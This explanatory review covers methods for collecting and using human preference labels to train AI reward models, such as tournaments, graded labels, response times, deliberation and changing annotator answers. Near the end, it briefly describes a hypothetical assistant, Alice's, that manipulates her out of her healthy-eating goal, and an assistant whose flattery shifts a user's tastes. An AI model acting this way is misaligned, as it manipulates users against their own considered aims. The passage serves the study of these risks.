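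A tournament can't replace a retest, because a judge can be consistent within a session but not between sessions. Pokharel and colleagues describe a judge who makes up a new random ranking for each session and answers every comparison accordingly. This judge's answers would never form a circle, but answers from two sessions would match only half the time. Someone whose answers follow from an arbitrary starting point, as in the experiments by Ariely and colleagues, could also look perfectly consistent within a session.

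Labels pooled from several people can form a circle even when each person is consistent. If three annotators rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this old voting paradox to show that no reward model can represent the preferences of some groups, even when each member has a strict ranking. To check whether an individual is consistent, a developer needs the same person to judge all three pairs. Records like those in HH-RLHF don't allow this because they contain only two responses.

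### Tournaments of AI responses

No published study appears to have asked people to judge AI responses in complete tournaments and then examined what the circles predict. So it is unknown whether annotators with fewer circles repeat their answers more often, whether their labels train better reward models, or whether, as Wu hopes, tournaments make labels depend less on the format of the question.

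*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) counted circles in the verdicts of AI judges comparing essays that people had graded from 1 to 6. The small model Gemma-3-4B produced many more circles than GPT-5.4-nano, yet its ranking of the essays was not significantly less accurate. Keeping the same verdict when the two essays swapped places was a better sign of accuracy, but only for essays of very different quality. Across judges, this consistency correlated 0.90 with ranking accuracy for those pairs and 0.25, which was not significant, for pairs of similar quality. If people are similar, developers would learn more about annotators from their consistency on easy comparisons than from their contradictions on hard ones.

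Pokharel and colleagues had three AI models decide which homeless households or emergency patients should come first. Llama had the fewest circular preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, but Qwen's rankings varied least from one run to the next. So in practice, too, the model that is most consistent in one of these ways may not be the most consistent in the other.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) trained models that can represent circular preferences, using circles constructed from rated responses in UltraFeedback. Both compared each pair of responses on a different quality, so that A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on a third quality. Because the circles were artificial, the results show that a model can learn circular preferences but don't show whether people have them.

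*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) takes the opposite approach. When labels form a circle, it corrects or down-weights those that contradict a reward model its developers trust. This makes sense when the circle comes from misclicks, but it would erase a real trade-off like the one between accuracy and warmth. The complete process, which combines people, AI models and retrieval, agreed with human checks more often than human annotation alone (84% against 76% on subjective cases). This comparison doesn't show how much the treatment of circles contributed.

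A tournament of four responses needs six comparisons, which would cost at least $6 per prompt at Lambert's price of $1 or more each. The real cost might be lower, because the annotator reads four responses rather than the twelve in six unrelated pairs. Unlike a repeated question, each comparison also adds a new pair to the training data. But all six labels concern the same prompt, so a developer with a fixed budget covers fewer prompts.

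Skipping some comparisons saves money but makes circles harder to find. Zhao and colleagues used 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category of paintings. In a simulation with substitute data, a ranking from that many pairs correlated 0.986 with the ranking from all of them. But a researcher needs all three comparisons in a triad to find a circle. Choosing half the pairs at random leaves only one triad in eight complete, or two or three of the 20 triads for six responses.

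### Ranking and best-worst scaling

Annotators can also rank several responses directly. One ranking of four responses yields all six pairwise labels, but it can't record circular preferences. An annotator who preferred B to A, C to B and A to C would have to abandon one of those preferences, and the developer couldn't tell from the ranking. The lack of contradictions in a ranking is therefore no evidence that the annotator is consistent.

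In best-worst scaling, the annotator sees four items and picks only the best and the worst. This settles every pair except the middle two, or five of the six pairs, because the best item beats the other three and the worst also loses to the two in the middle. Annotators judge many overlapping sets of four, and each item's score is the share of its appearances in which they picked it as best, minus the share in which they picked it as worst. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) cites evidence that 1.5 to 2 annotations per item are enough for reliable scores.

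To measure reliability, researchers usually split the answers at random into two halves, calculate scores from each half and correlate the two sets. *Word Affect Intensities* (2017) argues that agreement between annotators would be a misleading measure. If people disagree about which of two words expresses more anger, the words get similar scores, as they should.

In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), annotators judged how positive or negative about 3,200 words and phrases were. The split-half correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for a rating scale. Each method used about 32,000 answers per half, but a best-worst answer covers four terms, so each term appeared in about 40 best-worst answers per half and only ten ratings. Reading four words instead of one takes almost no extra time, but reading four long AI responses takes much longer than reading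 one.

In the painting study, the gap in split-half correlation was larger, at 0.84 for paired comparisons and 0.76 for ratings. *Baby Bear* (2024) compared interfaces for rating the sentiment of reviews. Those with one scale gave more consistent rankings than those with two, and a single slider was the fastest.

These results don't transfer easily to preference labels. Best-worst scaling is reliable largely because it places each item in several different sets, which requires many items that people can compare on one scale. A prompt may have only four responses, and adding responses to other prompts could mean comparing an answer about tax law with a poem, which makes little sense. A developer could still ask for the best and worst of four responses to one prompt, but the high reliability found for words is little evidence of how well that would work.

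### How much better, and how sure

Preference strength is how much better the chosen response is, while confidence is how sure the annotator is of having chosen correctly. The two often go together, but not always. Suppose two responses recommend different doses of a medicine, and an annotator knows that one dose is dangerous but is only 60% sure which. The safe response is much better, but the annotator's confidence is low. If two responses are instead identical except for a spelling mistake in one, the annotator is almost certain which is better, though the difference is slight.

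Binary labels can get such cases backwards. If annotators pick the safe dose 60% of the time and the correct spelling 99% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives score differences of 0.41 and 4.60, so the spelling mistake counts for far more than the dangerous dose. As Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) explain in *ResponseRank*, an assistant choosing between a safe option and one that is usually better but occasionally disastrous needs to account for how bad the disaster would be, not only which outcome people prefer.

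No published study appears to have tested whether people who state more confidence in a choice between AI responses are more likely to repeat it. The closest evidence comes from the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and from the kidney studies. The retest was too small to settle whether strong preferences are more stable, while the kidney studies found that difficult choices were less stable than easy ones. Asking people how strongly they preferred an option wouldn't have identified the preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found, so these ratings may not show whether a label depends on the format of the question.

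### Graded labels in training

Meta used graded labels to train Llama 2, an open model from 2023. Annotators rated the response they chose as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. The last category combines weak preferences with uncertain ones, although an annotator can be unsure about a large difference, as in the medicine example.

To use the grades, *Llama 2* (2023) subtracts a margin *m* from the difference between the scores:

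$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

In one version, the margins were 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four levels, from strongest to weakest preference. If the chosen response scores 1.39 higher, the loss is 0.22 with no margin but 1.79 with a margin of 3. With that margin, the difference would have to reach 4.39 for the loss to fall to 0.22. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart when annotators report a strong preference.

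Meta found that the margin improved the accuracy of its helpfulness model, especially on clearly different responses. Accuracy also depended heavily on the grade itself:

| Annotator's grade | Accuracy of the helpfulness model | Accuracy of the safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

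The test pairs for each reward model came from its own field. In the lowest category, both models were only slightly more accurate than guessing. Annotators also agreed less with one another on similar responses, so part of this drop may come from the labels rather than the reward models.

Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Lambert reports that there is still no standard way to use the grades.

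Some developers still use grades. The chipmaker NVIDIA asked annotators whether a response was slightly better, better or much better, with no option for a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared three losses on these labels. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, models trained with the ordinary loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5%. A model trained with a scaled loss, which counts a "much better" label three times as much as a "slightly better" one, scored 92.7%. With a different starting model, the ordinary, margin and scaled losses led to scores of 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7%, respectively. The gains were modest, but NVIDIA kept the scaled loss for a larger dataset in 2025.

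Nobody has established how much more a strong preference should count than a weak one. NVIDIA weighted the three grades of preference 3, 2 and 1, while *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tested weights of 10, 3 and 1. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that people choose such weights by intuition, without a model of how people assign grades.

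Their alternative estimates from the data how large the score difference must be before people use each grade. In a simple version with two grades, an annotator prefers A with probability σ(*s*), where *s* is A's score minus B's, and calls it "much better" with probability σ(*s* − *t*), where *t* is a threshold. If *s* is 1.39 and *t* is 2, the annotator picks A 80% of the time and calls it much better 35% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues report that their approach matches or outperforms existing methods. Their models predicted the grade to within one level about 85% of the time.

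A single set of thresholds may not suit every annotator. At a score difference of 1.39, an annotator with a threshold of 1 would call A "much better" 60% of the time, while one with a threshold of 3 would do so 17% of the time. A scaled loss would give the first annotator's labels more weight, though both have the same preference.

The 2025 NVIDIA data may have this problem. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that average grades from one vendor's annotators clustered around "better", while those from another's clustered around zero. They suggest that the first vendor may have trained people to give stronger judgments, but the second vendor's prompts were in other languages and may have been easier. Having both vendors grade some of the same pairs would help separate these explanations.

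Developers can also turn grades into probabilities. One published scheme treats "significantly better" as a 95% chance that the response is better and "slightly better" as a 75% chance. Unlike training on a single binary label, training on these soft labels stops widening the gap between two responses' scores once the gap matches the probability (2.94 for 95%). Developers could instead estimate the probabilities from retests. The agreement rates in the memory study correspond to choice probabilities of about 85% for strong preferences and 71% for slight ones, if every pair in a group is equally uncertain. By that estimate, 95% would be too high for strong preferences, but the retest was so small that this is only an illustration.

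### Response time as a measure of strength

Response time may reveal preference strength as well as unstable labels, because people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology, describes how this works. Evidence builds up with random ups and downs until it crosses a boundary for A or a boundary for B. The average direction and speed depend on *v*, the difference between the two scores. In the version used by *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), this implies:

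$$P(A) = \sigma(v), \qquad \text{average decision time} = \frac{\tanh(v/2)}{2v}$$

The choice probability is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. If each choice of A counts as +½ and each choice of B as −½, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals *v* exactly.

Response time could help when annotators differ in how strongly they prefer one response to another. Suppose one person scores response A 4 points higher than response B, while three others each score B 1 point higher. A's average score is 0.25 points higher, but the group picks B 55% of the time. In theory, the person with the strong preference would decide in about half the time the others need, so response times would reveal the difference in strength. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) builds on this idea. It assumes that a given decision time indicates the same strength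 of preference in everyone, although some people simply decide faster.

In practice, the strength of a preference may have only a tiny effect on decision time. According to the formula, someone with an 80/20 preference decides 13% faster than someone with no preference. If reading two responses takes 60 seconds and an undecided person needs another 10 seconds to choose, the 80/20 preference shortens the total from 70 seconds to 68.7. The extra time needed to read a slightly longer response would hide this difference.

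In the best direct test on AI responses, response time was not a useful measure of preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each comparison, and trained reward models to give larger score differences to stronger preferences. They ranked comparisons by strength within each annotator's answers so that differences in annotators' speed wouldn't matter. They suggest that annotators' additional tasks, such as justifying their choices, may have obscured any link between response time and strength.

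Using annotators' own ratings of whether a preference was clear or slight did little better. It raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy by 3 points, and the model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match ordinary training. But this requires several people to judge every pair, so it may not save money for a developer who now collects one label per pair.

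### Dropping the close cases

Developers often decide which labels to discard by how strong the preference is or how closely annotators agree. The researchers in the memory study, for example, discarded slight preferences. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected three to five grades per pair and kept the three closest to each other. They removed the 10% of pairs where those three were still far apart, and another 22% whose average rounded to zero.

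Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.49 to 0.88, but much of this increase comes from selecting which labels to keep. If five people answered a yes-or-no question by flipping coins, at least three answers would always match, so keeping the closest three would produce perfect agreement. The 0.88 therefore measures agreement among the remaining labels, not how consistently people judged the responses.

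The discarded labels may be valuable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information one label provides about the score difference is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that people choose the favourite. A label is therefore about five times as informative when people choose the favourite 60% of the time as when they choose it 95% of the time. In the NVIDIA data, annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness rating.

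The argument for discarding close pairs is that small biases, such as a preference for whichever response comes second, can decide their labels. If these labels mostly reflect such biases, the reward model will learn the biases.

Training only on strong preferences can also make a reward model overfit. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), a reward model quickly learned the pairs with the strongest preferences but then did worse on new data. The researchers calculated preference strength instead of asking annotators, so annotators' own ratings might give different results. Soft labels reduced the overfitting without removing any pairs.

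The researchers in the memory study left slight preferences out of both training and testing, so their results can't show whether the filter removed useful information. A developer could check by training one reward model on all the labels and another on only the strong ones, then testing both on new pairs, including slight preferences that annotators had confirmed by choosing the same response again.

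## Deliberation before judgment

Besides tournaments and confidence ratings, Wu proposes that annotators deliberate, by which Wu means settling on explicit criteria before committing to a choice. Wu didn't test this. Other researchers use "deliberation" for taking more time, writing down reasons or discussing the options with other people. Each procedure could make a label less dependent on how the developer asked for it, but could also distort it in a new way:

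| Procedure | What it could reduce | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Taking more time | Choices that rest on a first impression or a half-read response | Fatigue, and too much weight on small flaws |
| Writing down reasons | Choices that rest on whichever consideration came to mind first | More weight on qualities that are easy to put into words |
| Fixing criteria in advance | Weights that shift with the format of the question | Neglect of anything that isn't on the list |
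| Discussing with others | Individual oversights and misreadings | Conformity to the majority or to a confident speaker |

People often combine these procedures, which makes it hard to tell which one helped. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* quotes Benjamin Franklin's advice to list the arguments for and against a decision in two columns over three or four days. Either the list or the delay could explain any good decisions Franklin made this way.

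### Reading more carefully

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) studied how annotators read, using 300 people recruited on Prolific. Eye tracking usually requires laboratory equipment, so the researchers blurred the text and had participants uncover it with the mouse as they read. Each person judged ten pairs of responses from the "helpful" part of HH-RLHF, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

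In 54% of trials, annotators returned to a part of the text after leaving it. They re-read the response they chose in 38.4% of trials and the one they rejected in 25.4%. They skipped more words towards the end of responses, especially rejected ones, so some annotators had probably decided before they finished reading.

Annotators who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more often and spent about 7% longer on each word.

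These links are statistically significant but small. If the tests used about 3,000 observations (three pairs of annotators for each item), re-reading would be associated with roughly 6 percentage points more agreement, and going back and forth with roughly 7 points less.

The researchers didn't instruct anyone to re-read, so the study can't show that re-reading causes agreement. Careful annotators may both re-read more and agree with others more. Suppose half the annotators re-read in 80% of trials and agree with others 68% of the time, while the other half re-read in 28% of trials and agree 56% of the time. Even if re-reading never changes anyone's answer, agreement will be about 65% in trials with re-reading and 59% in trials without it.

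Annotators may also re-read after they have decided. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned last to the response they chose, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a final check. Annotators might decide quickly on an easy pair, confirm their choice and agree with one another, but go back and forth over a hard pair and end up disagreeing. This would fit the kidney studies, in which people took longer over the comparisons where they changed their answers more often.

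Telling annotators to re-read could also increase either behaviour, because going back and forth is a form of re-reading. To test the instruction, a developer would have to give it to a random half of annotators. Higher agreement in that half would not show that their answers were better, since a second look at a chosen response might only confirm a first impression.

### Writing down reasons

Asking people for reasons before they judge can change what they prefer. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with the experts than students who didn't. In a second study, with 243 students choosing college courses, analysing reasons again moved choices away from expert opinion.

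Timothy Wilson and different colleagues later acknowledged that expert opinion is a questionable standard for matters of taste. Someone who enjoys a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake. For the courses, "expert opinion" meant evaluations by other students.

*Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) therefore tested whether people were happy with their own choices. In the study, 43 female students looked at five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones. A random half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. All the students then rated the posters and privately chose one to take home.

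| | Wrote reasons | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the art posters (1 to 9) | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Average rating of the humorous posters (1 to 9) | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Chose an art poster | 14 of 22 (64%) | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| Later satisfaction (standard score) | −0.26 | 0.26 |

The last row comes from telephone calls 15 to 40 days later, which reached 40 of the students. The researchers asked whether the students still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much they would sell it for.

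Wilson and colleagues think that people mention whatever is easy to put into words. Someone might enjoy a Monet but find it easier to say that haystacks are boring, and then adopt the less favourable view that this reason implies. They think the reason fades after a few weeks and the original liking returns. The results fit this account, because just before choosing, the students who wrote reasons rated the posters they went on to choose at least as highly as the control group rated theirs. But the changed choices can't easily explain the whole drop in satisfaction. Even those who wrote reasons and still took an art poster averaged −0.10 on later satisfaction, although the groups are too small to support a firm conclusion.

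Later studies suggest that the effect isn't universal. Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, examined the effect of giving reasons before rating the options and found no significant differences between conditions in their first experiment. That experiment wasn't a direct replication of the jam or poster studies, and a non-significant result doesn't rule out a moderate effect. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, investigated whether the harm depends on the task. There is good reason to expect that it does, because someone explaining why a proof is valid may discover a mistake in it, while someone explaining why a poem is moving may only find something easy to say.

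Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, while well-informed people did not. Asking for reasons might therefore be safer when a doctor judges medical answers than when a crowdworker does.

Annotation projects often ask people to explain a choice after they make it, as Wu and de Langis and colleagues both did. Explaining a choice at that point can't change its label, though it could affect the next one. The explanations are also weak evidence of what caused the choice, since people readily invent justifications for choices they never made.

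### Fixing the criteria first

Setting criteria in advance can prevent some preference reversals. In the earlier example of accuracy and warmth, an annotator gave accuracy a weight of 0.7 when choosing and favoured response A, but weighted the two equally when rating and favoured response B. If the annotator committed to the 0.7 weight before seeing the responses, and kept to it, they would favour A in both formats.

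But someone who had committed to a weight of 0.6 would favour B in both. If the wording of the question about criteria moves people from 0.7 to 0.6, the construction effect has only shifted to an earlier stage, where it may be harder to spot because each annotator will then apply the weights consistently.

A long list of criteria can also make real differences harder to see. In their course study, Wilson and Schooler asked some students to evaluate every attribute of every course instead of analysing their reasons. These students' choices also matched expert opinion less well than the control group's. The researchers suggest that considering many attributes makes people's judgments more moderate, so they distinguish less between options. Developers who have annotators score every response on a long rubric should check for the same effect.

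### A graph of values

Criteria can also come from the public. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, developed a method for collecting values through interviews and then asking people which values are wiser. They tried it with a sample of 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics.

Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion, and said what the chatbot should consider in its answer. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what they themselves pay attention to in such choices. If someone began with a slogan, GPT-4 asked what good thing it was meant to protect or when they had acted on it. The interview produced a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of things to attend to. The list on one card about honesty, for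 example, includes doubts about the methods behind a claim.

GPT-4 next wrote short stories in which a person moves from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that type of situation. They call the result a moral graph.

They found the winning values with PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that has attracted many arrows. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, D gains from both judgments. In the abortion scenario, the value that women with experience of the decision expressed most often rose towards the top as more votes came in. This is slight evidence that the method finds expertise, because it is only one value in one scenario.

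The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. The median participant took 15 minutes.

Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle and describe the graph as coherent. But 85 values form 3,570 pairs, and 100 arrows can connect at most 3% of them. Contradictions have few opportunities to appear with so few comparisons, as in incomplete tournaments.

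The stories are a more serious problem, because the researchers had GPT-4 make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could test this by having GPT-4 write an equally persuasive story for the opposite change and showing it to other participants. If majorities approved of both changes, the arrows would measure GPT-4's persuasiveness rather than which value people find wiser.

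Training a model with a moral graph would also require preference labels. A developer would look up the winning value for a situation and have annotators or an AI judge rate how well each response fits it. Klingefjord and colleagues left this training for later work. They were preparing to fine-tune a model on a larger graph and didn't yet know whether users would prefer the result.

### Discussing with others

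Discussion can correct mistakes, but it can also make labels look more reliable than they are. Suppose five annotators each have a 70% chance of picking the correct answer of two. If they judge independently, any two of them agree 58% of the time, and the majority is right 84% of the time. If they talk first and all adopt the first speaker's view, they always agree but are right only 70% of the time. They would be right more often if they listened to someone who had checked the facts.

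Political scientists use deliberative polls to study the effects of discussion. A sample of the public answers a survey, reads briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups and answers the survey again. Comparing the two surveys shows whether opinions changed, but not whether the reading, the discussion or the extra time changed them. In citizens' assemblies, randomly selected people discuss an issue at length. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) notes that research suggests these assemblies can bring opinions together or polarise them, and can lead to better or worse decisions.

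Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, replaced face-to-face discussion with an AI mediator. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement under ideal conditions for debate. Groups of about five people in the United Kingdom used it to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

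1. Each person privately writes an opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A reward model predicts how each member would rank them, and a simulated election selects a few to show the group.
3. Members rate and rank these statements, then privately criticise the winner.
4. The mediator writes revised statements, and members rate and rank them too.
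5. Members choose between the winning original and the winning revision.

In 75 groups, one member acted as a mediator and could earn a bonus for writing a statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the AI outperforms a skilled mediator. In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. In a further experiment with 245 people, participants also ranked revisions that used the critiques above statements written without them, which showed that the critiques themselves contributed to the preference for revised statements.

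Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a group split three to two scores 20 points and one split four to one scores 60. The average rose by about 8 points. Since one person changing sides can add 40 points, the rise equals about one extra person joining the majority in every five groups. In a comparison experiment, 372 people rated one another's opinions without any mediation, and the average didn't change.

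The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. Random changes in people's answers would tend to cancel out across so many participants, so the larger shifts probably reflect real effects of the procedure. The shifts could still be temporary, because participants gave their second ratings right after the discussion.

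Besides changing some minds, deliberation may have helped participants find better words for views they already held. In 60.3% of rounds they said that their view hadn't changed, but in 66.6% they said that the final group statement expressed it better than their original opinion did, so they must have given both answers in at least a quarter of rounds. Some may just have liked the mediator's prose, though.

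In a follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025) argue that AI mediation might ease the trade-offs between broad participation, political equality and meaningful discussion, but that this will take further empirical, technical and theoretical work. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. This objection matters less for annotation, which aims to produce good labels rather than build relationships between annotators. A greater concern for developers is that any bias in the human rankings of earlier statements used to train the mediator's reward model could influence which statements a group sees.

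### Improved or replaced?

Deliberation might help someone discover what they prefer, or it might give them a different preference. Three tests could help to distinguish these outcomes: whether the answer lasts, whether it holds in other formats, and whether the person later stands by it. So far, researchers have applied them only in part:

| Study | Same answer after a delay | Same answer in another format | Later endorsement |
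|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, posters | Not tested | Not tested | Lower after writing reasons, about 25 days later |
| de Langis and colleagues, re-reading | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Klingefjord and colleagues, moral graph | Not tested | Not tested | High, but only right after taking part |
| Tessler and colleagues, group statements | Not tested | Ratings and rankings both favoured the AI's statements over the human mediators' | High, but only right after taking part |

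The only test of endorsement after several weeks therefore counts against deliberation. But it involved 43 students choosing posters and tested only one procedure, writing reasons, so it is weak evidence about whether an annotator should check a medical answer more slowly.

A better experiment would adapt the delayed test suggested earlier for question formats. A random half of annotators would judge pairs of responses immediately, and the other half would deliberate first. A month later, both groups would judge the same pairs again in a different format, without deliberating. Suppose 60% of the first group and 40% of the second initially choose the concise response. If both groups are at 60% a month later, the effect of deliberation has worn off, as Wilson and colleagues would expect. If the gap remains, the effect has lasted.

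Even a secretly swapped photograph can change later choices, so a lasting effect isn't necessarily an improvement. To help determine whether the considered answer deserves more authority than the quick one, the researcher would also need the annotators' own verdict. A third group could judge each pair immediately and again after deliberating. Where their two answers differed, they could say a month later which one they stood by, without knowing which came first. This would be a harder test than showing them only their considered answer, the way PRISM showed participants only their old instructions.

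## Which answer should count when answers change

An annotator compares two replies to a user who wants feedback on a first short story. The blunt reply explains that the plot makes no sense and the dialogue is wooden. The gentle one raises the same problems after some praise. On Monday the annotator prefers the blunt reply, and on Thursday the gentle one. A developer who has both labels must still decide what to train on:

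| Train on | When this would be justified |
|---|---|
| The first answer | Something distorted the second, such as tiredness or a new screen layout |
| The last answer | The annotator learned something or thought again in between |
| The average | The annotator sees merit in both replies and judged equally well on both days |
| A considered answer | A third judgment, made after careful thought, deserves more trust than the other two |
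| None | The annotator had no preference on either day, or the question was too vague |

The date alone justifies nothing, because an annotator may be wiser on Thursday or just more tired.

Averaging conflicting answers by training on both labels pulls the two replies towards the same score. If the developer discards both labels instead, the difference between the scores depends on labels for similar replies. Averaging therefore makes sense only if the wavering reveals something about the replies. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when an annotator weighs legitimate considerations differently on different occasions, but not when the answer depends on the wording of the question or the order of the replies.

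### Legitimate and arbitrary changes

Keswani and colleagues argue that training should follow legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection, and ignore arbitrary ones, such as those that come from fatigue or wandering attention. Their kidney study shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. In later sessions, the more consistent half of the 404 participants tended to base their choices on fewer of the patients' characteristics. A developer should prefer their earlier choices if they were tired and taking shortcuts, but their later ones if they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from the choices alone and also need to collect people's reasons.

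Asking people for their reasons would help, but people can also give fluent reasons for choices they never made. Tiredness should build up during a session and lift after a break, so an answer that persists after a break is more likely to reflect a settled view, although boredom with the whole study would persist too.

Misjudging why someone's answers changed can do harm. Some training methods give recent choices more weight, which is appropriate when people have really changed their minds. If they are instead getting tired, these methods would magnify the effect of fatigue. Other methods treat conflicting labels as noise, which suits lapses of attention but could discard evidence of a real change of mind.

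Some causes don't clearly fit either category. Perhaps on Wednesday someone harshly criticised the annotator's own writing. The annotator now knows better how a beginner might feel, but may also still be upset. The experience is relevant to judging which reply would encourage a beginner to keep writing, but not to judging which reply describes the story's faults more accurately.

The distinction is hardest to apply when AI responses themselves caused the change. Imagine that the annotator spent Tuesday and Wednesday using an assistant that always answers gently. They might have changed their mind for any of these reasons:

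- The assistant showed them good evidence that beginners revise more after encouragement.
- They got used to gentle replies, and blunt ones now sound rude.
- The assistant praised their own work, and they came to enjoy praise.

The first change is legitimate because the annotator could check the evidence without the assistant. The second involves neither reflection nor fatigue. People acquire many harmless tastes through familiarity, but Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences which adapt to their surroundings are no better informed than the ones they replace.

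One test is whether the annotator still stands by the new preference after learning what caused it. This would catch some manipulation, but a thoroughly persuaded person would pass. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical woman, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for fast food. The assistant, trained to maximise her satisfaction, soothes her worries about health instead. Alice ends up eating badly and is sincerely content, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

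### What the annotator's judgment is for

Which answer should count also depends on why the developer asked. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, supply evidence about something, or hold some authority of their own over how the system behaves. Evidence can concern a fact or the views of a community, and the difference matters when an answer changes:

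| Annotator's role | What the changed answer is | What to train on |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | An error on one of the two days | Whichever answer the designers would give |
| Evidence about a fact | Weak evidence, because the answers conflict | The more reliable answer, or other people's answers |
| Evidence about a community's views | A sign that this person is undecided | Half a vote for each reply |
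| Authority | A revised decision | The later answer, if the rules allow revision |

OpenAI's researchers took the first approach in their 2022 work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Coyne quotes them as saying they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and notes that they tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If a company's guidelines call for frank criticism, the annotator's Thursday answer is wrong, even if it came from long and careful thought.

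If the question is which reply actually helps beginners improve, the annotator is a witness who has contradicted themselves. If they are right 70% of the time on each day and the errors are independent, the two answers cancel out. If practice has raised their accuracy to 80% by Thursday, the odds in favour of the gentle reply, with no other information, are:

$$\frac{0.8/0.2}{0.7/0.3} \approx 1.7$$

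This is a 63% chance that the gentle reply is more helpful, compared with 80% if the annotator had answered only on Thursday.

If an annotator has authority, their later answer can count even if it is no more accurate than the earlier one, just as a parliament can amend a law without proving that the old one was mistaken. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator could have such authority. A representative group might, if the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. A member's change of mind would then matter through its effect on the group's vote. If a panel of 25 preferred the blunt reply by 13 to 12, one member of the majority switching sides would reverse the result. The panel would need rules about when to vote again, or the developer could keep asking until it got the answer it wanted.

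Coyne recommends giving annotators different roles for different questions. Designers can reasonably decide the style of their own product, while the correct dose of a medicine should be settled by evidence. Whether a word is offensive depends on what the community thinks. For politically controversial questions, Coyne favours giving a representative group authority. The choice between a blunt and a gentle reply is mostly one of style, so on this account the developer has little obligation to follow the annotator's change of heart, unless the gentle wording hid a medical warning.

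Instructions to annotators rarely specify a role. If a developer asks only which reply is better, an annotator might choose the one the company seems to want on Monday, then on Thursday choose the one they would like to receive themselves. Both answers could be right, even if the annotator's preferences haven't changed. Coyne suggests that unclear roles may partly explain why annotators often disagree with one another, and the same confusion could make one person inconsistent. A developer could test this by stating the role in the instructions and checking whether test-retest agreement rises.

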